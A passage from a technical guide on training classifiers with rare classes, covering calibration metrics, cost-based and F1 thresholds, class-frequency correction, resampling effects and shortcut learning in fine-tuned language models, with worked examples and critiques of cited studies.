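Pre-training greatly reduced errors on rare classes, but it also helped the common ones. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two columns shrank from 4.4 points to 1.7, but on CIFAR-100 it shrank only from 6.4 to 5.9. Removing the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 raised the total error by only 2.1%, so the gains did not come only from ImageNet containing the same kinds of objects. Hendrycks and colleagues measured only final errors, so their results do not show whether pre-training shortens the early stage or helps the model in some other way.

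A developer can check this for a particular model by recording recall on each class of the training data every few steps, starting before the first update. If minority recall falls and then begins to rise, the run probably needs more steps. If minority recall reaches 100% on the training data but stays low on held-out data, the model has passed the early stage, and training longer is unlikely to help.

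## Checking calibration and choosing a threshold

A model that never predicts the rare class may only need a decision threshold below the usual 0.5. Checking its predicted probabilities before retraining can reveal this. But the probabilities can also mislead, because they can be correct on average without helping to identify which cases belong to the rare class.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases it gives a 30% chance of being positive, about 30% should be positive. Most models give nearly every case a different probability, so the usual check groups cases with similar probabilities. A reliability diagram sorts the test cases into bins by predicted probability, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's share of positives against its average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points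 below it mean the predicted probabilities are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |*q*ₘ − *p*ₘ|

Here bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *N* test cases, *q*ₘ is its share of positives and *p*ₘ is its average predicted probability.

Many papers use a version of ECE that compares the probability of the class the model chose, called the confidence, with how often that choice was right. This can hide errors on a rare class. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence. It answers "positive" 10 times and is right 3 times, and it answers "negative" 90 times and is right 77 times. Its accuracy is 80%, so its confidence-based ECE is zero, even though only 30% of its positive answers are correct. The formula above gives an ECE of 0.10.

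Class-wise ECE treats each of the *K* classes in turn as the positive class and averages the results:

class-wise ECE = (1/*K*) Σₖ Σₘ (*n*ₘₖ/*N*) × |*q*ₘₖ − *p*ₘₖ|

*Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) introduced class-wise ECE and describes an image network that was almost calibrated by the confidence-based test but far from calibrated on a single class. Because class-wise ECE is an average, it can still hide large errors. In a worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), it is 0.18 while the worst bin is off by 0.48. A very rare class can also have a low ECE when the model ignores it completely. If 1% of cases belong to a class, a model that always gives it zero probability has an ECE of only 0.01 on that class.

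### Why a useless model can be perfectly calibrated

A model that has collapsed to the best constant prediction is perfectly calibrated. If 10% of cases are positive, it predicts a 10% probability for every case, so all test cases fall in one bin and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), makes this visible. In a bin where the model predicts *p* and a share *q* of cases is positive, the average squared error is

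*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Let *w*ₘ be the share of cases in bin *m* and *ȳ* the overall share of positives. Averaging over the bins and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₘ(*p*ₘ − *q*ₘ)² − Σ *w*ₘ(*q*ₘ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the share of positives differs between bins, and uncertainty depends only on the data. A constant model puts every example in one bin, so *q* equals *ȳ* and the resolution is zero.

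The table applies the formula to models from earlier sections. For all of them, the data has 10% positives and the uncertainty is 0.090. The cue model outputs 73% when its cue is present and 2% when it is absent, which match the true frequencies of positives in the original data.

| Model | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 30% for every positive, 8% for every negative | 0.142 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
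| Cue model, original data | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Cue model, after the shift | 0.352 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.290 |

The second model separates the classes perfectly, yet its ECE is much worse than the constant model's. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful model should have a Brier score below the uncertainty term. A low score alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that always outputs zero has a Brier score of 0.02 when 2% of cases are positive.

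### Overconfidence and collapsed score ranges

Two further numbers describe the direction of a calibration error. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, obtained them by fitting

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

to test data, where *p* is the model's probability and *P* is the corrected one. The calibration slope is *b*. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, as they often are after overfitting. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1, and a negative intercept means that the probabilities are too high on average.

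A calibration slope well above 1 means that the scores are too close together. For example, all of a model's scores might lie between 8% and 12%, with the positives mostly near the top. This model can rank cases to some extent, and stretching its scores would make them more useful. If positives and negatives are spread evenly over that narrow range, the slope is about zero and stretching the scores would not help. A histogram of each class's scores usually shows which is the case.

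More training data does not necessarily fix overconfidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points when it trained on 5% of the rows and by 6.6 points when it trained on all of them. ECE was highest at 10% of the rows and lowest at 20%, but the differences were about as large as the variation between seeds.

### Calibration does not rule out a shortcut

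In the table above, the cue model is perfectly calibrated on the original data but badly calibrated after the shift, so checking calibration on the original test set would not reveal the problem.

Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for the same pattern in real models. They fine-tuned BERT and four similar models on eight text datasets. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, 92% to 97% of predictions met this definition, and all five models had an ECE of 0.01.

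A well-calibrated model can therefore still rely heavily on keywords. The study does not show that the keywords were harmful, since "President" is a fair clue that a story is about world news, and Bihani and Rayz did not test the models on shifted data. They also concluded that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but some of the supporting numbers are doubtful. On film-review sentiment, one model had an F1 of about 95% and an ECE of 0.47. A two-class model could get both only if its confidence were close to 50% on nearly every review. Comparing accuracy with the probability of the positive class, instead of with the confidence, would produce an ECE like this.

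*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, describes calibration as degrading faster than accuracy when the data distribution shifts. More training data from the original distribution may not help. In a synthetic regression experiment from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reversing a spurious correlation raised the squared error about 18-fold regardless of training set size, though the experiment did not measure calibration.

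### Moving the threshold or retraining

A model that always predicts "negative" may need only a lower threshold if its AUROC is well above 0.5. If its AUROC is about 0.5, a lower threshold would flag positives and negatives at the same rate, and only retraining can help.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues give an example in which changing only the threshold could correct low recall. They trained logistic regression models to recognise malignant ovarian tumours in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had one. The AUROC was about 0.80, but at a threshold of 0.5 the models found only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised recall to roughly 70%. Specificity, the share of benign tumours that the models correctly classified as benign, fell from 96% to about 75%. In their simulations with 1% positives, the median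 recall at 0.5 was zero, the same recall as a model that always predicts the majority class.

With few positives, AUROC itself is uncertain. For a model with no ranking ability, its standard error is

√((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀))

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 12 positives and 108 negatives this is 0.09, so any AUROC below about 0.67 is compatible with chance.

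### Setting a threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. Flagging a case with probability *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, where *C*_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Not flagging it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN, where *C*_FN is the cost of a missed positive. Flagging is cheaper when *p* is above

*t* = *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. The rule assumes calibrated probabilities.

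Net benefit scores a set of decisions on the same basis:

net benefit = (TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / *N*

The helpline model in the first section found 12 of 18 high-risk calls, with 3 false alarms among 60 calls. At *t* = 0.1 its net benefit is 0.194, compared with 0.222 for flagging every call. If a missed high-risk call is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model flags too few calls. At *t* = 0.2, where a miss is four times as bad, the model has the higher net benefit, 0.188 compared with 0.125 for flagging every call.

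### Why thresholds chosen for F1 misbehave

Many developers instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities this threshold is half the best achievable F1. F1 equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of real positives and the number of positive answers. Flagging one more case with probability *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if *p* is greater than F1/2. A calibrated model whose best F1 is 0.6 therefore needs a threshold of 0.3, and no calibrated model needs one above 0.5.

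The rule gives an absurd result for a collapsed model that outputs 0.10 for every case. Flagging everything yields an F1 of 0.18, and half of that is 0.09. The model's outputs are all above this threshold, so the rule flags every case. Tuning the threshold has switched the model's prediction from "no" to "yes" for every case, raising F1 from 0 to 0.18 although the model has learned nothing. On a two-class task, macro-F1 would reveal the problem by falling from 0.47 to 0.09.

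Macro-F1 gives no such warning when each item can have many labels, each with its own threshold. Lipton and colleagues assigned subject terms from a list of 26,853 to biomedical articles. With the thresholds that maximised macro-F1, the model assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. It had almost no information about these terms, and its best F1 on "Platypus" was below 0.0005.

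Small validation sets can cause the opposite mistake. If the highest-scoring case happens to be positive, flagging only that case can give a higher F1 than flagging everything. With 1% positives, this can happen in validation sets of up to about 10,000 cases. An F1-based threshold also depends on how common positives are in the validation data, whereas a cost-based threshold stays the same as long as the probabilities are calibrated.

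### Correcting for a changed class frequency

Developers often train a model on balanced data and then use it where positives are rare, which makes its probabilities too high. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

odds of positive given *x* = [P(*x* | positive) / P(*x* | negative)] × *π*/(1 − *π*)

The bracket measures how strongly the input *x* points to the positive class, and *π* is the share of positives. If the inputs within each class stay the same, only *π* changes, so

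new odds = old odds × [*π*_new/(1 − *π*_new)] / [*π*_train/(1 − *π*_train)]

If a model trained on balanced data outputs 0.8, the predicted odds of a positive are 4. The overall odds of a positive were 1 in the training data, but they are 1/9 where 10% of cases are positive. The corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is a probability of 0.31. The same correction turns an output of 0.5 into 0.10, so keeping the threshold at 0.5 flags every case with more than a 10% chance of being positive.

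With more than two classes, one multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescales the results to sum to one (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, 2021). For example, a threat-level model trained on balanced data might give a report 30% for Low, 30% for Medium and 40% for High. Adjusting for the class proportions in Wang and colleagues' test set changes these to 66%, 21% and 12%, which makes Low the most likely level instead of High.

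Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected resampled models, with the same AUROC.

The correction shifts every case's log-odds by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that any error in the log-odds also stays the same size. If the distribution of inputs within each class changes too, as it does when a shortcut no longer correlates with the label, the correction no longer applies.

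### How resampling damages calibration

Common ways to balance training data are to discard majority-class cases, repeat rare ones or create synthetic rare ones with SMOTE. The formula predicts how much each method should raise the model's probabilities for the rare class. The table compares these predictions with the calibration intercepts that van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured after resampling.

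| Data | Positives before balancing | Predicted intercept | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The close match suggests that most of the damage in these logistic regression models came from the change in class frequency. Resampling did not improve AUROC. Refitting the intercept on the original data brought its median back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in all but one condition. In that condition, undersampling had left about 25 cases per class to train a model with 24 predictors.

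In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six algorithms and 18 simulated scenarios. When classes were imbalanced, resampling again made most models overestimate risk. Recalibrating the models did not always fix their calibration, but the method used adjusted only the intercept and left the slope unchanged. With 2% positives, boosted decision trees had a slope of 0.84 without resampling and 0.22 after SMOTE, which means that their log-odds after SMOTE were more than four times too large.

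Methods that also correct the slope work better. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested Platt scaling, which fits both a slope and an intercept, on two kinds of tree-based model and five datasets. It reduced the average ECE after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. Models trained on the original data had an ECE of 0.052, but Liu did not recalibrate them, so the result is not evidence in favor of SMOTE. The class-frequency formula did not correct the miscalibration SMOTE caused, probably because synthetic cases also change the distribution of features in the rare class.

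The worst result in Liu's study came from undersampling a dataset with 34 positives, which raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the size of the training set, about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample had the same distorted class frequencies, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the distortion from that of sample size.

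Recalibration can therefore undo much of the harm, but resampling is worthwhile only if it also improves the ranking. It did not improve the ranking in *Tipping the Balance*, where Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Carriero and colleagues did find exceptions. With 2% positives, undersampling raised the median AUROC of one algorithm, the support vector machine, from 0.71 to 0.84.

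These studies used tabular data, so the size of the effect in fine-tuned language models is uncertain. SMOTE studies rarely test for this effect, and none of the 71 empirical studies in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reported a calibration measure.

### When there are too few rare cases

Measuring calibration on a rare class takes more data than measuring recall, because binning splits the few positives into even smaller groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives five test cases a probability of 80%. The share of positives among them will differ from 80% by 13 points on average, just by chance. ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps, so they do not cancel. Small test sets therefore make ECE too high as well as unstable. When *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured ECE on random samples from a set of 771 examples, samples of 50 gave a mean of 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038, while samples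 of 500 gave a mean of 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Bootstrapping does not fully solve the problem. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially for well-calibrated models.

With a dozen positives, it is safer to use simple checks, such as comparing the average predicted probability with the share of positives, plotting the scores of each class, and fitting a calibration intercept to pooled cross-validation predictions. More flexible corrections can overfit. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the smallest training set left only 14 items for fitting several temperatures, which divide a model's scores to make its probabilities less extreme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites evidence that 50 labelled examples from a new setting can restore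 most of the calibration a model loses there. But if 10% of cases are positive, those 50 examples include only about five positives, enough for a rough correction of the intercept at best.

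## Why small, skewed datasets favour shortcuts

Once a model has learned how common each class is, it can lower its training loss further only by using its input. Both a shortcut and the target signal can often help it do so. Training tends to favour the shortcut if the pre-trained model already represents it more clearly than the target signal and few training examples contradict it. A small dataset with a rare class usually has few such examples.

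### How a cue lowers the loss first

Suppose a model is trained on the 100 cases from the first section's worked example. Ten are positive, and the cue appears in 8 of them and in 3 of the 90 negatives. If the model predicts from the class frequencies alone, its loss is 0.325. If it also uses the cue and assigns the right probability to each case, its loss is 0.160, so the cue alone removes about half the loss.

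The gradient on an output weight starts at *π*(1 − *π*) times the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes. For the cue this is 0.09 × 0.77, or 0.069. Suppose the pre-trained model represents the target signal faintly, through an activation that is 0.2 for every positive and 0 for every negative. This activation separates the classes perfectly, but its gradient is only 0.018, about a quarter of the cue's. After the model has learned the cue, the activation's gradient falls to 0.008 because the model makes much smaller errors on eight of the ten positives.

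Label skew shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so it slows learning without changing which feature the model learns first.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found a similar preference in trained networks, which sometimes used an easy feature instead of a more predictive one. The networks also suppressed features they didn't use, including some that predicted the label perfectly.

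### Extractability and training evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether two measurements could predict which feature a fine-tuned model would use. One was extractability, which is how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from what the pre-trained model provides. They measured it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. The relative extractability of the target signal is

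MDL(shortcut) / MDL(target signal)

and a value above 1 means that the target signal is easier to extract. The other measurement was the training evidence against the shortcut, defined as the share of examples that contain the shortcut without the target signal.

The first experiment used a small network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the shortcut. When the target signal was the presence of the number 1, relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network learned the right rule even though only 0.1% of the examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target signal was that the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was 0.001, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

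The researchers then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, starting from 2,000 examples. In one task, the target signal was whether "ever" appeared within the scope of a negation, as the grammar required, and the shortcut was the presence of a negative word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains the shortcut but is ungrammatical. Across 20 pairs of target signals and shortcuts, the easier the target signal was to extract, the fewer counterexamples a model needed for near-perfect performance. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target signal was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

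These are correlations. Lovering and colleagues did not change a feature's extractability to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, may have a particularly strong preference for easy features. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and simpler networks from scratch on synthetic tasks. The transformers handled noisy features better but had difficulty learning complex features, even when these were highly predictive and data were plentiful.

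### What a few counterexamples can teach

Pre-trained models can learn a lot from a small share of counterexamples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines MNLI, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In most MNLI pairs with heavy word overlap, the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can use overlap as a shortcut. HANS, a separate test set, includes pairs where this shortcut fails, such as "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer". Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%.

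| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs in which the first sentence contained every word of the second but did not imply it. When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most overlap, most of the pre-trained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The models had therefore learned from the counterexamples, and pre-training alone was not enough for them to do well on HANS.

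The counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training too early can therefore hurt accuracy on counterexamples as well as on rare classes.

Models need many more counterexamples to overcome some shortcuts. The training data for one paraphrase task had 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs, and larger models and more pre-training barely helped on a challenge set of similar counterexamples. The challenge set's sentences were longer and more complex, and even training on nearly 12,000 examples from it raised accuracy only to around 90%.

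The 727 counterexamples are less than 0.2% of MNLI, so a dataset of 300 examples with the same share would probably contain one or none. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) gave RoBERTa-large the task as a fill-in-the-blank prompt and fine-tuned it on 512 examples per class. A random sample of that size would contain about three of Tu and colleagues' counterexamples.

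Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on MNLI from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered it on HANS from 62.6% to 54.8%. On the HANS pairs designed around word overlap, accuracy dropped below 10% when the second sentence did not follow from the first. Varying the number of epochs did not change the overall result, so the amount of training data probably mattered more than the number of steps. Penalising large changes to the pre-trained weights raised HANS accuracy to 60.2% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points, which suggests that fine-tuning had overwritten useful knowledge.

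### Memorising the exceptions

A large model can keep using a shortcut and still fit every training example, by memorising the cases where the shortcut fails. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in image classifiers. One task was to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut because few of the blonde people were men. The researchers weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally.

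The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74% on test photographs. Networks large enough to fit all the training data scored below 40% on this measure, although their average accuracy was better. They had fitted the blonde men in the training set without learning a rule that worked for other blonde men. Without the weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. In a simplified linear model, training ends at the solution with the smallest weights that fits all the data, and each memorised example adds to the size of the weights. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *n*_min the number that contradict the shortcut. If the shortcut is much less noisy than the target signal, the smallest squared size of the weights, ‖*w*‖², satisfies

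using the shortcut: ‖*w*‖² ≤ *a* + *b* × *n*_min

using the target signal: ‖*w*‖² ≥ *c* × *n*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses a noisy target signal has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut gives the smaller weights.

Label skew can make a shortcut fit the training data better than the target signal does. Suppose the cue appears in 80% of positives and 3.3% of negatives, as in the worked example, and the model misreads the target signal in 8% of cases in each class. The table shows how many of 100 training cases each rule would get wrong, which the model would then have to memorise.

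| Positives in the training set | Always "negative" | Cue | Target signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 12 | 8 |

The target signal leaves the fewest cases to memorise when the classes are balanced. With 10 positives, the cue leaves the fewest, and always predicting the majority class leaves only two more than the target signal. Only two cases then show that positives can occur without the cue. This count treats all rules as equally easy to learn, so a cue that is also easier to extract than the target signal would have a further advantage.

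When the rare class has few examples, irrelevant features can also become accidental cues. Among 1,000 irrelevant features that each occur in half of all texts, about 55 would appear in at least 8 of 10 positives by chance. With 50 positives, probably none would appear in at least 40. Relying on such features is ordinary overfitting, and held-out data can reveal it only if those data include enough positives.

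Relying on a true shortcut can lower a model's loss on test data from the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved this for a class of regression models.

### When imbalance creates the shortcut

Class frequencies can themselves turn a harmless feature, such as a text's language, into a shortcut. Jung and van der Plas (2024) demonstrated this with multilingual BERT in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*. One experiment used French and English pairs from XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI's task. The skewed training set had equal shares of the three classes and of the two languages, but 50% of the French pairs were entailments and 17% were contradictions, with these proportions reversed in English.

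Language alone now helps to predict the label. Answering "entailment" for French and "contradiction" for English is right on 50% of the training data, compared with 33% for any constant answer. Knowing the language lowers the best achievable loss only slightly, from 1.10 to 1.01, but this was enough to affect the model, which labelled 41% of English pairs and 28% of French pairs as contradictions on a balanced test set.

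A second experiment used Amazon reviews in six languages, three with mostly high ratings and three with mostly low ones. A logistic regression classifier, trained to identify the language from the fine-tuned model's final activations, measured how separable the languages had become. Chance accuracy is 50% for XNLI and 17% for the reviews.

| Measure | Balanced training data | Skewed by language | Skewed, with per-language weights |
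|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, XNLI | 81.0% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Task accuracy, reviews | 58.0% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Language identification, XNLI | 61.5% | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Language identification, reviews | 61.3% | 84.7% | 70.9% |

After fine-tuning on the skewed XNLI data, language identification accuracy also rose from 61.4% to 89.9% on Wikipedia articles, which were not used in fine-tuning.

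Jung and van der Plas then compared the skewed model with the balanced one using SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution to a prediction by masking tokens and observing the change. Tokens that were informative in the balanced model generally contributed less in the skewed one. Tokens that had contributed almost nothing in the balanced model shifted the skewed model's predictions towards whichever label was over-represented in their language, so the skewed model was partly acting as a language identifier.

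The last column of the table comes from weighting each example by the number of examples in its language, divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of examples that share its language and label. A French contradiction gets a weight of 2 and a French entailment 0.67. The weighting undid part of the damage, which supports the view that the skew caused it. Weighting by class alone would have had no effect, because the classes were already balanced overall.

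A model can also use the clinic, recording device or annotator as a shortcut if class frequencies differ between them. Collecting extra rare-class examples from a new source may therefore fix the overall imbalance but create a shortcut, because the source now predicts the label.

### A synthetic task where a stronger cue helped

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a result that seems to contradict this account. They trained tiny transformers from scratch to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead, and they varied how often this gave the correct label. A run counted as generalising if, at any logged point, it correctly answered all 2,048 test cases in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table shows the share of 30 runs that generalised. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that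 move information between positions.

| Model | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang call their proposed explanation shortcut saturation. At 90% agreement, the model quickly learns the shortcut and fits most of the data. Examples with near-zero loss produce almost no gradient, so the remaining 10% dominate training. A two-layer model has enough capacity to learn the true rule from them, while a one-layer model keeps relying on the shortcut. At 50% agreement, the shortcut is useless, so the model never saturates on it.

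Chou and Hoang's gradient measurements are only weak support. At the end of training at 90% agreement, the gradient from contradicting examples was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from agreeing ones in the one-layer, one-head model, and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer, two-head model. But agreeing examples were nine times as common in training, so a ratio of 9 means the two sets' overall gradients are equal in size. In the one-layer model, the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, as expected of a model that has stopped improving. The higher ratio in the two-layer model varied widely between runs, and Chou and Hoang measured it after many of those runs had generalised.

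They did not test another possible explanation. According to theoretical work that Paren reviews, parity tasks are difficult because they lack simpler partial patterns that would lower the loss. At 90% agreement, learning whether one number is odd does lower the loss and is also a step towards the full rule. If this is why the cue helped, a cue unrelated to the target signal, such as a clinic's stock phrase, would not help in the same way.

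The result also has limited relevance to rare classes, because "imbalance" here refers to how often the cue agrees with the label, and the two classes were about equally common. Even at 90% agreement, the training set held about 1,640 counterexamples, and training lasted 15,000 epochs. A second layer did not always help. On one three-class variant, a one-layer model generalised in 50% of runs, while no two-layer model did so in more than 27%. With stronger weight decay on the original task, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs generalised at 90% agreement, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut.

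### Model size and pre-training

More pre-training can make the target signal easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) concluded that RoBERTa learns to favour linguistic features over surface ones, but only after abundant pre-training.

Model size can also help, even with very little fine-tuning data. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on as few as 16 examples. Models with at least 6.7 billion parameters often did at least as well on HANS as on the original task. With more data, the smallest models improved on the original task but still did poorly on HANS.

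This seems to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger networks do worse. The results may differ because a larger pre-trained language model also represents the target signal better, whereas widening an image network only adds capacity. The OPT results do not show that size protects against label skew, because the training samples had equal numbers of each class. On the paraphrase task, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority-class baseline.

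Larger models still learn shortcuts when the correlation is strong. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added artificial shortcuts to reviews and emotion-labelled comments, then fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models. For instance, the higher a restaurant review's rating, the more likely it was to contain "honestly" or a synonym. The table shows how far macro-F1 fell when the researchers reversed or rearranged the correlation in the test data.

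| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of "honestly" in restaurant reviews | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Formal or casual style in restaurant reviews | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style in comments | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Opinions on aroma when rating a beer's palate | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, but the losses were not consistently smaller for the larger or the newer model. Llama 3 8B was barely affected by the synonyms, yet it lost more than BERT on formal style and aroma. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may also be better at detecting subtle cues. For Llama 2 13B, the drops on synonyms and aroma were not statistically significant.

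Results for a still larger model are also mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 70B with a 3-billion-parameter model on an instruction-following test. After supervised fine-tuning on data with 90% spurious examples, the larger model scored lower (0.314 against 0.338). With 10% spurious examples and a different training method, it scored higher (0.424 against 0.374).

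Reliance on shortcuts may also depend on how much of the model a developer updates. *Belief-Sim* (2026) removed suspected cues from its test inputs and counted how many predictions changed. On one dataset, 11% changed for a fully fine-tuned Qwen model and none for a version with only the classification head tuned. Most of the other models in the paper showed little reliance on the cues under either method.

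## Testing for shortcuts with partial inputs and shifted data

Reliance on a shortcut varies so much between models and datasets that a developer has to test for it in each case. The easiest test takes only one more training run, using part of the input. Removing or swapping a suspected cue requires an edited copy of the test set, creating minimally edited pairs requires an annotator, and testing on data from another site or period requires new labelled examples.

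### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only the part of the input that should not be enough to answer. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training examples.
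4. Score it on the shortened test examples.

If the new model clearly beats the majority-class baseline, the remaining part of the input predicts the label by itself.

The best-known results come from natural language inference, the task in MNLI. The possible answers are entailment, contradiction and neutral, and it should be impossible to choose between them from the second sentence (the hypothesis) without the first (the premise). Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on SNLI, about 550,000 sentence pairs based on image captions. Its accuracy was 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, against a majority-class baseline of 33.3%.

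The hypotheses give away the label because of how crowd workers wrote them. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" were contradictions. Román Jaimes found such phrases by scoring each two-word phrase *w* against each label *l*:

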